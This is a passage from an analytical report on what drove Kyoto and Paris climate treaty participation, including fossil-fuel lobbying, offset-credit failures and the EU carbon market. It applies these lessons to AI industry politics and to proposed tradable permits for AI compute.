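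For each year, the researcher takes the countries that have not yet ratified and calculates the share that do so that year, called the hazard rate. If 20 out of 100 countries ratify in the first year, the hazard rate is 20 per cent. If another 20 ratify in the second year, it is 25 per cent, because only 80 countries were left. A country that has still not ratified when the data end stays in the calculation up to that point, without any assumption about what it does later.

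The model then estimates how a country's characteristics raise or lower its hazard rate:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying hazard rate in year t, x is a characteristic such as the share of fuel in a country's exports, and β is the estimated effect of that characteristic. If β is −0.01 per percentage point and one country's fuel share is 50 points higher than another's, its hazard rate is exp(−0.5) times the other's, or about 61 per cent of it. Real models include several characteristics at once, so that the estimate for fuel does not just reflect other differences, such as many oil exporters being autocracies.

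### Stand-ins for abatement cost

No dataset records what each government expected Kyoto to cost, so researchers have to use proxies. *Exploring the Nature of Strategic Interactions in the Ratification Process* (Sauquet, 2011) used the share of fuel in exports and followed 164 countries from 1998 to 2009, by which time 84 per cent had ratified.

Countries that exported more fuel tended to ratify later. If other countries' decisions are held fixed, the estimates imply that a country with half its exports in fuel had a hazard rate of ratification 28 to 54 per cent lower than one that exported none. Sauquet interprets only the direction of the effect, because each ratification may also influence other countries, which these percentages don't account for. The result was statistically weak in some versions of the model, where an effect this large could arise by chance about 13 per cent of the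 time even if fuel exports made no difference.

Fredriksson, Neumayer and Ujhelyi (2007), in *Kyoto Protocol cooperation*, studied the timing of ratification in 170 countries. According to Sauquet, they found that fuel exports reduced participation. Sauquet treats fuel exports as a sign of how strongly oil companies lobby the government. Fuel exports are only loosely related to the cost of membership, since most large oil exporters took on no target by ratifying.

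A better test of cost is whether a state had to accept a target. In Sauquet's main models, the hazard rate for ratification was 38 to 47 per cent lower for Annex I states than for otherwise similar states. This fits the joining condition, since only Annex I states had targets to meet. But the estimate was statistically significant in only two of the four models, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

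McLean and Stone found that the quotas governments obtained in the Kyoto bargaining did not affect ratification. Cost may still have mattered to governments, although this finding seems to suggest otherwise. States with high costs, such as Australia and Iceland, tended to ask for looser targets. If the bargaining evened out what the targets would cost, generous quotas would not predict ratification even if every government cared about cost.

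Von Stein (2008), in *The International Law and Politics of Climate Change*, explains why cost might matter more under Kyoto than under the 1992 convention. Strict commitments make it harder for members to shirk, but they may deter the states whose conduct is furthest from what the treaty requires. Flexible rules could reduce this deterrent effect. Von Stein used data on an earlier pilot programme for offset projects to estimate what states expected to gain from offset credits.

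Zahran, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Ecological Development and Global Climate Change*, focus on countries' readiness to act instead of the cost of acting. They report that economic, political and cultural development explained a substantial part of the differences in whether and when countries ratified Kyoto. Sauquet found no clear effect of income after controlling for education, democracy and Annex I membership. Income is hard to interpret because rich states can afford cuts more easily but were also much more likely to have a Kyoto target.

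### Democracy and corruption

Democracies ratified Kyoto sooner in every version of Sauquet's model. The same simple conversion used for fuel gives a country rated free by the research organisation Freedom House about twice the hazard rate of one rated not free.

Fredriksson and colleagues found that more activity by environmental groups raised the probability of ratification, and that the effect was larger in more corrupt countries. They had expected this because they reasoned that a corruptible government responds more readily to lobbyists of any kind, including environmental ones. The effect of corruption on ratification therefore depended on who was lobbying.

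### The influence of other states' decisions

The broadest study covers about 180 countries and 255 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. It appears in Kalbhenn (2010), *Democracy, International Interlinkages and Cooperation over Shared Resources*, as a chapter written with Thomas Bernauer, Vally Koubi and Gabriele Ruoff. By 2000, the average country had ratified 35 of the treaties. France had ratified 132, the United States 74 and China 50.

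This study uses trade as a share of GDP to stand in for cost. The chapter argues that environmental rules act like a tax on exports, so they cost open economies more. Countries that traded heavily were less likely to ratify, but the effect was small. Doubling trade relative to GDP lowered the odds of ratifying in a given year by about 8 per cent. Among 22 major treaties, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

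Other states' decisions had a larger effect. When the share of a region's countries that had ratified a treaty rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another country there would ratify in a given year rose by roughly a third. Belonging to more international organisations also made ratification more likely. Moving from the most autocratic to the most democratic end of the scale raised the odds by only about a fifth, and this result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The data end before most states had decided whether to ratify Kyoto, so they describe environmental treaties in general, many of which were much cheaper to join than Kyoto.

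The two studies disagree about how states respond to one another.

| Factor | Sauquet: Kyoto | Kalbhenn: 255 treaties |
|---|---|---|
| More ratifications worldwide | Less likely to ratify | More likely |
| More ratifications nearby | No clear effect | More likely |
| Ratification by main export markets | More likely | Not tested |
| Ratification by funders of offset projects | More likely | Not tested |

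Sauquet interprets the first result as free riding. But in any given year, the number of ratifications is practically the same for every country, so a study of a single treaty can hardly separate the effect of that number from the effect of time. In Sauquet's main models, the underlying hazard rate rises more than fivefold every year, which is implausible, and the negative effect of the growing number of ratifications offsets that rise. A study of 255 treaties can compare treaties that have many members with treaties that have few in the same year, so the positive effect it finds is more credible, at least for treaties in general.

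Sauquet's result on offset projects also calls for caution, because part of the association arises automatically. The model links each developing country to the states that had funded projects there by 2009, but a country could host projects only after ratifying. A country that never ratified therefore had no funders to follow.

The result on trading partners does not have this problem. Sauquet repeated the analysis with countries paired by their place in the alphabet and found that the partner's decision had no effect, as expected if the trade result reflects real ties. The trade result also fits American senators' concern that industry would move abroad. When a state's main customers accept limits too, its firms have less to fear from competitors, and its own cost of joining falls. Bernauer and Perrin (2010) argue more generally that other states' ratifications signal what a treaty will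 cost to carry out and how it will affect competitiveness. Other states may therefore influence ratification partly through cost.

### Ambition and credibility under Paris

States also ratified Paris at different speeds, but each government had already chosen its own target, so the speed of ratification is weak evidence about cost. The size of the targets is better evidence. In *The domestic politics of international climate commitments*, Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2020) compared the ambition of 170 countries' targets. Democracies and countries vulnerable to climate change promised more, while countries with a higher GDP or more coal rent (income from coal beyond what it costs to produce) promised less.

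Coal rent is a better proxy for abatement cost than the share of fuel in exports, because coal is usually the first fuel a country has to give up when it cuts its own emissions. The results for coal rent and vulnerability together support both dimensions of Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's grid. The result for GDP is harder to interpret. A large economy should gain more from each cut, but its target may also look unambitious compared with its fair share of a global limit, since most fairness rules require more of rich countries. The same target can look demanding compared with what the country would otherwise emit.

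Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, asked more than 800 climate policy experts how likely governments were to keep their pledges. The experts rated the most ambitious pledges as the most credible, and Europe scored high on both. Stable, capable political institutions explained much of why the experts trusted some pledges more than others.

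Countries with dependable institutions, many of which had already paid for climate policies, seem to have both promised more and inspired more confidence. If governments had used bold targets mainly to cover up weak policies, the more ambitious pledges should have been less credible. But credibility here rests on expert opinions about future conduct, which may partly reflect a country's general reputation.

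### Problems with the evidence

Most states in the Kyoto studies had no emissions target, so ratification cost them little and made them eligible for offset projects. Their decisions therefore provide almost no evidence of how governments weigh expensive commitments. In *Mitigating Global Climate Change*, Dolsak ranked 91 countries on a scale from signing and ratifying the 1992 convention to passing domestic climate policies. This scale can distinguish states that only joined from states that acted, which a study of ratification alone cannot do.

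Emissions per unit of GDP, another possible stand-in for cost, can rank states in the wrong order. In the 1990s Russia emitted far more per unit of GDP than Japan, which seems to imply a higher cost, but Japan's Kyoto target was much harder to meet. A better measure would multiply the gap between a state's expected emissions and its target by the cost per ton of closing it. Experts could disagree widely about that figure even for one country, as the American estimates from 1998 show.

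Only 38 states appear in Kyoto's table of targets, and many did not decide independently. The 15 EU members ratified together, and ten others were waiting to join the EU. McLean and Stone found that European countries ratified in lockstep and offered most of the other participants incentives such as EU accession. Of the remaining 13 states, only the United States never ratified. No statistical method can establish from one refusal why states refuse. Even fewer states host companies that train frontier AI, so a statistical study of who joins an AI pause would have the same problem.

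With so few cases, comparing individual countries closely may be more useful than running a regression. Harrison and Sundstrom (2007), in *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, compared Annex I countries and concluded that economic costs and electoral interests mattered a great deal, even where leaders felt a moral duty to act. They also found that leaders' convictions could prevail where political power was centralised.

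### Findings that hold up

Evidence that fossil fuel interests hold states back is fairly consistent. States where these interests were stronger tended to ratify Kyoto later and set less ambitious Paris targets, although researchers measured both the interests and the outcomes in different ways. Cost probably affected what states promised more than whether they joined, because governments with high costs could often get easier terms before joining.

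There is also good evidence that trading partners and neighbours influence states' decisions, though Sauquet found no effect of neighbours on Kyoto ratification. The finding that democracies ratified Kyoto sooner is reasonably secure as an average, but it did not hold for the United States, which never ratified. These models give Fiji and the United States equal weight, although Kyoto's effect on emissions depended mostly on a few large states.

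## Industry lobbying on climate treaties and on AI limits

States with strong fossil fuel interests tended to ratify Kyoto later, but statistics cannot show how those interests influenced governments. A limit on emissions costs a coal company far more than it costs the average household, so only the company has a reason to hire lobbyists. Whether a state joins a treaty depends on the cost as its government counts it. Suppose a limit costs coal companies 5 and gives everyone else a benefit of 8. The country gains 3, but a government that gives the companies' loss double weight counts a loss of 10 against a gain of 8 and rejects the limit.

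### The Global Climate Coalition

In the United States, the companies with the most to lose organised early. The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989 with 16 members, who wanted to avoid binding limits like those the Montreal Protocol had imposed on chemical companies. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax records, testimony, archives and interviews. Membership peaked at 79 companies and trade associations in 1991. On average, electric utilities made up about 22 per cent of the members, as did coal, steel and rail companies combined, while oil and gas companies made up 15 per cent. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, represented all the major oil companies from the start.

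By 1990 the coalition was telling Congress that the science was uncertain, that cuts would harm the economy and that any agreement had to include developing countries. In Rio in 1992 it called on developing countries to cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle believes it chose this demand because developing countries would never accept it, and their refusal would rule out binding limits for anyone.

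The coalition's argument about the science did not last. In December 1995 the IPCC concluded that humans had a discernible influence on the climate. The same month, the coalition's own scientists told it in an internal memo that virtually all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false. The coalition joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC report's key chapter, but governments endorsed the report anyway.

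After that, the coalition argued mainly about cost and the exemption for developing countries. In 1997 its officials met members of Congress every week and helped Byrd and Hagel gather support for their resolution. That September it helped launch a $13 million advertising campaign with the theme "It's not global and it won't work".

Talking points for a White House meeting in June 2001 credited the coalition with helping to persuade President Bush to reject Kyoto, though officials have reason to flatter the lobbyists they meet. The coalition had sent 25 people to the Berlin conference but failed to prevent the Berlin Mandate, and it failed again at Kyoto. It did better in the Senate, where a minority could stop a treaty. When it tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most member companies saw no need because they thought the Senate would block ratification.

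### Cost studies with industry support

The coalition also publicised studies of what Kyoto would cost. The Energy Information Administration compared its forecast with several others in *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol*, a chapter of its 1998 report. It noted that industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, had supported the studies by the forecasting firm WEFA and by Charles River Associates "to some extent". The electric utilities' research institute, EPRI, paid for its own work. The table shows the results for 2010, in 1996 dollars, if the United States made all its cuts at home.

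| Study | Carbon price per metric ton | Loss of potential GDP | Loss of actual GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | $280 | $73 billion | $102 billion (1.0%) |
| Charles River Associates | $295 | $82 billion | $227 billion (2.1%) |
| WEFA | $265 | $60 billion | $332 billion (3.2%) |
| Energy Information Administration | $348 | $79–94 billion | $437 billion (4.2%) |

The Global Climate Coalition could influence the debate by choosing which case to publicise. It did not need inflated figures, because the government's forecast of the loss of actual GDP was higher than any of the industry's. In a summary of four studies, the coalition called the cases without emissions trading, with losses of $225 billion to $440 billion in 2010, "the most likely scenarios" (Global Climate Coalition, 2000). It described the cases with trading, which cost $120 billion to $210 billion, as optimistic because governments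 had not yet written the rules.

The summary also included WEFA's estimate of 2.4 million lost jobs, with a map of the losses by state. WEFA projected losses in every state, from 279,000 jobs in California to fewer than 5,000 in the least affected, so every senator had a local figure to quote. Brulle reports that Paul Bernstein, an economist at Charles River Associates, later said that he and his colleagues had deliberately not fully examined the cost of doing nothing about climate change.

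### The departure of BP, Shell and the carmakers

BP left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, and Shell followed in 1998. A photograph in Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action* shows activists protesting against Shell's membership at the company's annual meeting in May 1997. Ford left in December 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors left in early 2000. Shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action added to the pressure on members to leave. In March 2000 the coalition restricted membership to trade associations, and it disbanded in early 2002.

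Most of these companies gave up little by leaving, because by 1998 the Senate was very unlikely to ratify Kyoto. BP took a bigger risk by leaving more than a year before governments agreed on the treaty. But BP remained a member of the American Petroleum Institute, which kept opposing the treaty. A company can publicly leave one lobby group and still support the same position through another.

### How much companies spent on climate lobbying

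The coalition spent $8.3 million in all, according to its tax filings, which begin in 1994. Companies spent far more lobbying Congress directly once it seemed likely to pass a climate law. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched lobbying reports for terms such as "greenhouse" and "cap and trade" and estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion on climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9 per cent of all federal lobbying. The amounts in the table are in 2016 dollars.

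| Congress | Climate lobbying | Climate bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | $58 million | 64 |
| 2003–2004 | $58 million | 80 |
| 2005–2006 | $93 million | 100 |
| 2007–2008 | $443 million | 124 |
| 2009–2010 | $716 million | 248 |
| 2011–2012 | $315 million | 114 |
| 2013–2014 | $229 million | 234 |
| 2015–2016 | $154 million | 92 |

Spending on climate lobbying tracked the chance that a law would pass more closely than it tracked the number of bills. It reached $362 million in 2009, when Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency and the House passed a bill to cap emissions. Members introduced almost as many bills in 2013–2014 as in 2009–2010, but none had much chance of passing under a divided government, and organisations spent less than a third as much.

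Over the whole period, electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and the transport sector $252 million. Together with general business associations, these sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. The ratio overstates the opposition to climate laws, because lobbying reports do not show which side a company took and some utilities supported the 2009 bill. The House passed that bill despite the imbalance, but the Senate never voted on it. Brulle cites research showing that money has few consistent effects on lobbying outcomes, but that defenders of existing policy have a large built-in advantage. Opponents of an AI pause would have the same advantage in any country that needs a new law to join one.

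### Domestic conflict or free riding

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that domestic conflict between winners and losers explains weak climate policy better than free riding between states, the explanation economists have given. If free riding were the main problem, they reasoned, governments would do little without a treaty and would adjust their policies to what others did. Their review of national policies supported neither expectation. Finland, Sweden and Norway, for example, taxed carbon in the early 1990s, before any treaty required them to cut emissions.

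Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of free riding do not predict either. In the example of states A, B and C, A makes its cut without a treaty and regardless of what the others do, while B and C free ride, so early action by some states is compatible with free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintained their position.

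Comparing countries by population is a fairer test of whether free riding explains weak climate policies. A country with more people bears more of the damage from its own emissions, so if free riding were the explanation, populous countries would charge more for carbon than similar but smaller ones. Carbon prices in 2020 did not follow this pattern. Voters do not seem to insist on reciprocity either, since Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found little public support for cutting emissions only if other countries did the same.

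Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe climate politics as a conflict between owners of assets that lose value when governments limit emissions, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that lose value when emissions go unchecked, such as coastal property. So far, owners of fossil assets have been a large barrier to effective policy. Colgan and colleagues expect the conflict to intensify as both sides come closer to losing everything they own. Green, in *Existential Politics*, adds that owners of clean energy assets are still few and politically weak, and proposes using international tax, finance and trade rules to increase their number.

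The asset theory fits the American record well. The coalition drew most of its members from industries that burned, dug up or transported fossil fuels, and companies spent most when a law threatened them. But the domestic conflict also depended on other countries. The exemption for developing countries gave American steel companies a stronger reason to fight the treaty and gave the coalition an argument that appealed to voters with no stake in steel. Free riding, or the fear of it, can therefore strengthen domestic opposition even if governments do not copy one another's policies.

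### Companies that gain from limits

Some companies can gain from a limit on emissions. Amanda Kennard argued in 2020 that a company may support a regulation that raises its own costs if the regulation hurts its competitors more. Suppose a carbon price adds $1 to the cost of a unit of electricity from gas and $2 to the cost of a unit from coal, and coal plants set the market price. The price of electricity then rises by $2, and the owner of a gas plant earns an extra $1 on every unit.

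Lobbying on the 2009 bill fit this pattern. According to research that Brulle reviews, utilities with many gas plants tended to lobby for it, and utilities with many coal plants tended to lobby against it. Companies with very low or very high emissions lobbied the most, while those in between spent relatively little.

Some companies supported climate laws for another reason. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach found companies that belonged both to a coalition in favour of climate legislation and to a coal industry group that opposed it. He concluded that they preferred no law but wanted to influence the terms of any that passed. When legislation became less likely, the companies in the supportive coalition stopped lobbying for a law.

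### AI companies' political spending and support for pacing

The AI industry began spending on elections before Congress had passed any general limit on AI. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes candidates who want strict state regulation. It started with more than $100 million, about 12 times what the Global Climate Coalition reported spending in eight years, without adjusting for inflation. Meta founded its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

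In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research on new AI. In the climate case, by contrast, the main American union federation warned of job losses, and its members' employers opposed the treaty too. Several AI industry leaders have also said they would support managing the pace, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind.

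It is unclear what they would be supporting, since IFP found "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. In IFP's own version, the government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Companies that crossed one would get incentives to move staff and compute into safety research, new applications or serving customers. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. This policy is much weaker than an AI pause and would cost the companies less. A company that moved compute from research to customers might even earn more in the short run.

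In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes his plan, which starts with independent safety reviewers inside companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards, and governments would eventually reach a global agreement. The plan also includes strict limits on AI chip exports. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, agreed that the industry should slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, according to ETV Bharat. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

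Chipmakers have different interests from the companies that buy their chips. Nvidia, the largest, opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. A strict ceiling on training compute would reduce demand for its products, and it would lose foreign customers under export limits. IFP's version of pacing would threaten its sales much less, because companies would still need chips to serve their customers. But IFP combines its pacing proposals with tighter export controls, which Nvidia has more reason to resist.

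### Costly commitment or a leader's advantage

Leading companies may support a limit to stay ahead, but whether it would keep them ahead depends on its form. A ban on all new training would preserve the current ranking, while a ceiling at the level of today's best system would stop the leaders and let other companies catch up. Export limits on chips would help American leaders in either case by slowing their Chinese competitors.

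Self-interest explains some of the responses to Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest models, while Meta was trying to catch up and had more to lose from a general slowdown. Self-interest explains Musk's support less well, since xAI was also behind. It also doesn't show that Amodei or Altman is insincere, because people can fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit their company. Anthropic and OpenAI also have strong reasons not to slow down alone. According to Homeland Security News Wire, they are competing for customers ahead of planned share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

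So far the companies have mostly made promises that require little of them or depend on others. Anthropic promised to admit outside reviewers whatever its competitors did, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. That is a small burden if reviewers can only report what they find, but it could be a large one if they could stop a training run. The common standards and the global agreement depend on what competitors and governments do. Conditional promises may also persuade fewer people. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger's *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports experiments on climate policy in ten countries, in which a government's pledge increased support for ambitious policy abroad only if it was unconditional.

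Choices that lose a company money or market share would be better evidence. A leading company could endorse a specific bill with penalties, or a ceiling that let its competitors catch up. It could also hold back a finished model while a competitor sold a similar one, although outsiders would have to rule out ordinary technical problems as the reason. Lobbying reports would be less useful because they show how much a company spent but not which side it took. Researchers would also have to check the positions of the company's trade associations and the political committees its executives fund. Brockman's donations make Altman's statements weaker evidence of what OpenAI would accept, although the donations do not commit the company, and a person can oppose state laws while supporting an international limit.

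The planned share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could provide another test, because a company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe the main risks to its business. If either company expected a binding limit to reduce its income, it should say so in its prospectus. Investors could then compare that warning with the company's growth forecasts.

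## Emissions trading as a model for tradable compute quotas

The American climate bill of 2009 would have capped emissions and let companies trade the right to emit, as the Kyoto Protocol already let states do. In early 2026 researchers published two proposals to apply this method, known as cap and trade, to the computing used for AI.

Under cap and trade, a regulator sets a limit on total emissions, issues allowances for that amount, and requires every participant to hand in one allowance for each unit it emits. Participants that need fewer allowances than they hold can sell the rest.

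Suppose states L and H each emit 10 units, and a treaty gives each of them 9 allowances. Cutting a unit costs L 10 and H 50, so separate cuts would cost 60 in total. If L instead cuts two units and sells its spare allowance to H for 30, each state gains 20, because H pays 30 instead of 50 and L receives 30 for an extra cut that costs it 10. Total emissions fall to 18 either way, but the trade reduces the total cost of the cuts from 60 to 20.

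Trading separates who cuts from who pays. In every row of the table below, L makes both cuts and only the initial allocation changes.

| Allowances for L and H | L's net gain | H's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| 9 and 9 | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| 10 and 8 | +40 | −60 | −20 |

Each allowance that negotiators move from H to L is worth 30 to L. The allocation can therefore serve as the side payment (s in the joining condition), and no parliament has to vote money for it.

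### How a project earned an offset credit

Developing countries had no cap, so before the Clean Development Mechanism could give a project there offset credits, someone had to estimate what would have happened without the project. Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, describes the procedure:

1. The developer writes a design document. It estimates the baseline, meaning the emissions to expect without the project, and explains how the developer will measure actual emissions. It must also show additionality, which means that the cuts would not happen without income from credits.
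2. The host country's government approves the project, and an independent auditor checks the document after a period for public comment.
3. The scheme's Executive Board registers the project.
4. The developer runs the project and reports its measured emissions.
5. An auditor verifies the reports.
6. The Board issues one credit for each tonne by which emissions fell below the baseline, after subtracting any emissions that the project pushed elsewhere.

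For example, a wind farm might replace coal power that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes a year. If the wind farm causes 5,000 tonnes of emissions elsewhere, it earns 95,000 credits, and a buyer in a country with a target can emit 95,000 tonnes more. World emissions stay the same. But if the company would have built the wind farm without the credits, the buyer's extra 95,000 tonnes are a net increase.

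Buyers had little reason to check credits closely, because a company could use even a worthless credit to comply, whereas it would suffer from buying faulty steel. Both buyers and sellers gained from a high baseline, which left only the auditors and the Board to prevent one.

### HFC-23 and the inflated baseline

The most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Wara calculated that a typical factory produced 30 grams of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide, with each kilogram of refrigerant. At €10 a credit, destroying that gas earned €3.51 and cost about €0.09, while the refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60. By January 2008, HFC-23 projects had received 55 per cent of all the credits issued.

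A factory in this position gains by producing more waste. The chemical company DuPont had cut the waste rate at its American plant to 1.3 per cent, but factories in developing countries reported 2 to 4 per cent. The Board allowed a baseline of at most 3 per cent, and the 19 participating plants averaged 2.99 per cent. It also admitted only existing plants, so that nobody would build one just for the credits. But these plants' output grew by 50 per cent in the baseline years, more than the 33 per cent analysts had expected. Wara calls this evidence circumstantial, since demand for refrigerant was also rising.

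The 19 plants expected to earn about 82 million credits a year for destroying HFC-23, worth some €820 million at €10 each. Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year. China took 65 per cent of its factories' credit income in tax, so part of the difference worked as a side payment to China. The tax revenue also gave the Chinese government a reason not to order factories to destroy the gas, because a legal duty could have ended the credits. Wara suggested replacing the scheme with a fund like the Montreal Protocol's, which does not give anyone a right to emit.

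### How many credits represented real cuts

Additionality was harder to judge for power stations, because governments and utilities build them for many reasons. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a review for the European Commission, concluded that 85 per cent of the projects it covered, and 73 per cent of the credits available from 2013 to 2020, were unlikely to represent additional cuts of the size claimed. Only 2 per cent of projects were very likely to do so. *Clean Development Mechanism*, a summary by INFRAS, which worked on the review, identifies wind and hydroelectric plants as projects that companies would most probably have built anyway.

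Kyoto had a separate scheme, Joint Implementation, for projects in states with targets. As a safeguard, the host state had to cancel one of its own allowances for every credit it issued, so if a credit did not represent a real cut, the host would have to make another cut to compensate. The safeguard failed in Russia and Ukraine, which could cancel surplus allowances they would never need.

Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimated that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts, and that their use may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. They examined a random sample of 60 projects, according to BBC News' *Carbon credits undercut climate change actions* (2015). Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that national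 governments regulated 97 per cent of projects, and that Russian chemical plants produced more of the greenhouse gases HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride to earn credits for destroying them.

Companies in the European Union's carbon market used almost two-thirds of these credits. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* quotes Kollmuss's estimate that their use may have undermined the EU's target by about 400 million tonnes. The EU had refused to let its companies use Russia's surplus allowances, but using many of these credits had much the same effect. The EU restricted the credits in 2013, after companies had already received hundreds of millions of them.

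The broadest review, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), also covers credits that companies buy voluntarily. It combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that 812 million of the 972 million credits examined did not represent real cuts.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real cuts |
|---|---|
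| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| SF6 destruction | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | None detected |
| Forest management in the United States | None detected |

HFC-23 projects did best, although they were the most notorious. Factories in developing countries had vented the gas before the scheme began, so most of what they destroyed was a real cut, even if some inflated the amount. Chinese wind farms earned most of their income from selling electricity, and farms with credits were at least as profitable, before counting credit income, as farms without them. Probst and colleagues' figures cover only about a fifth of all credits issued, and other project types may have done better or worse. The researchers blame lax rules and developers' freedom to pick favourable data and assumptions.

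Stricter rules would reduce the faults but could not eliminate them. Many are inherent in crediting, according to *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a summary by Öko-Institut, which led the 2016 study. It is always uncertain whether a project would have happened without the credits, and developers know more about their projects than regulators do.

### The European carbon market

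Companies under a cap do not need to prove what they would otherwise have emitted, because a regulator only has to compare their emissions with their allowances. But the cap can be too high. When the EU opened its market in 2005, governments gave companies more allowances than they needed. When this became clear from the first year's emissions data in spring 2006, the allowance price fell from about €30 a tonne to less than half that within weeks. It was close to zero by the end of 2007, because companies could not carry the surplus into the next period.

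A second surplus built up after the financial crisis of 2008, when factories produced less and companies covered some of their emissions with cheap offset credits. By 2013 companies held about 2 billion spare allowances, and an allowance cost around €5. The EU then postponed auctions, lowered the cap faster, and from 2019 moved spare allowances into a reserve. The price briefly passed €100 in 2023.

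Emissions under the EU cap have fallen by roughly 47 per cent, according to Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. The cap is not the only cause, since European governments also subsidised wind and solar power over the same years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* notes that trading systems now cover about a quarter of world emissions, but steep cuts have not followed. It contrasts them with the American market for the pollution that causes acid rain, which succeeded in the 1990s. Conditions there were easier because the market covered a small number of closely regulated power plants, which could fit a fairly simple filter.

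The EU could correct its mistake because its institutions can change the cap without every member's consent, whereas Kyoto's parties could not change a state's target without that state's consent. A compute treaty whose first quotas were too generous would have the same problem as Kyoto unless its members agreed in advance on a rule for tightening them.

### Risk-weighted permits for training

Christoph's article, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, proposes a cap on the total compute used in high-stakes training runs over a given period. A regulator would identify these runs by their compute and related signs of capability, then auction permits that developers could trade. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the cap. Some of the auction revenue could pay for audits and safety work in countries that lack them, so a side payment would come from the revenue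 rather than from the initial allocation of permits.

Independent evaluators would also give each developer a risk multiplier. For example, a run that uses 100 units of compute might need 80 permits if the developer has strong safeguards and 150 if it has weak ones. This rewards spending on safety, but it means that a cap on permits does not fix the total amount of compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, 1,000 permits would allow 2,000 units of compute. An AI pause would need a separate limit on unweighted compute.

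Christoph argues that compute is easier to regulate than carbon, because cloud companies already record and bill for the use of their chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that regulators could use these records now. But the records leave out companies that train in their own data centres, and a customer can split its work among several providers. Existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Meters built into the chips could check those figures, but Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Permits could therefore work much sooner among companies that cooperate with a regulator than among states that expect one another to cheat.

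Christoph acknowledges that compute is not itself harmful, that developers might split their work to stay below a threshold, and that monitoring could turn into surveillance of private research.

### Allowances for running AI systems

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a market with a different purpose, which is to reduce AI companies' energy use and let smaller companies earn money from being efficient. Their allowances cover only inference, or running a trained system. They reject a general cap on compute for AI development as "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A company could therefore train a system of any size without allowances, so the scheme would not work as an AI pause.

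Companies would receive their allowances free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that charging for them would drive companies abroad. The regulator would calculate each company's share as

A = O × B × C

O is the amount of computing the company does, B is a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computing, and C is a factor that the regulator can raise or lower for particular companies. If two companies each do 100 units of computing, and B and C are both 1, each gets 100 allowances. If one needs only 80 and the other 120, the more efficient company can sell its spare 20 to the other. Companies could also save allowances for later years.

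Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to show that the market would reduce computing. A company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units of computing without the market and (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with it, where a is the cost of a unit of computing, b is the price of the allowance for it, and k describes how performance improves with more computing. If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company's computing falls from 1 unit to 0.5.

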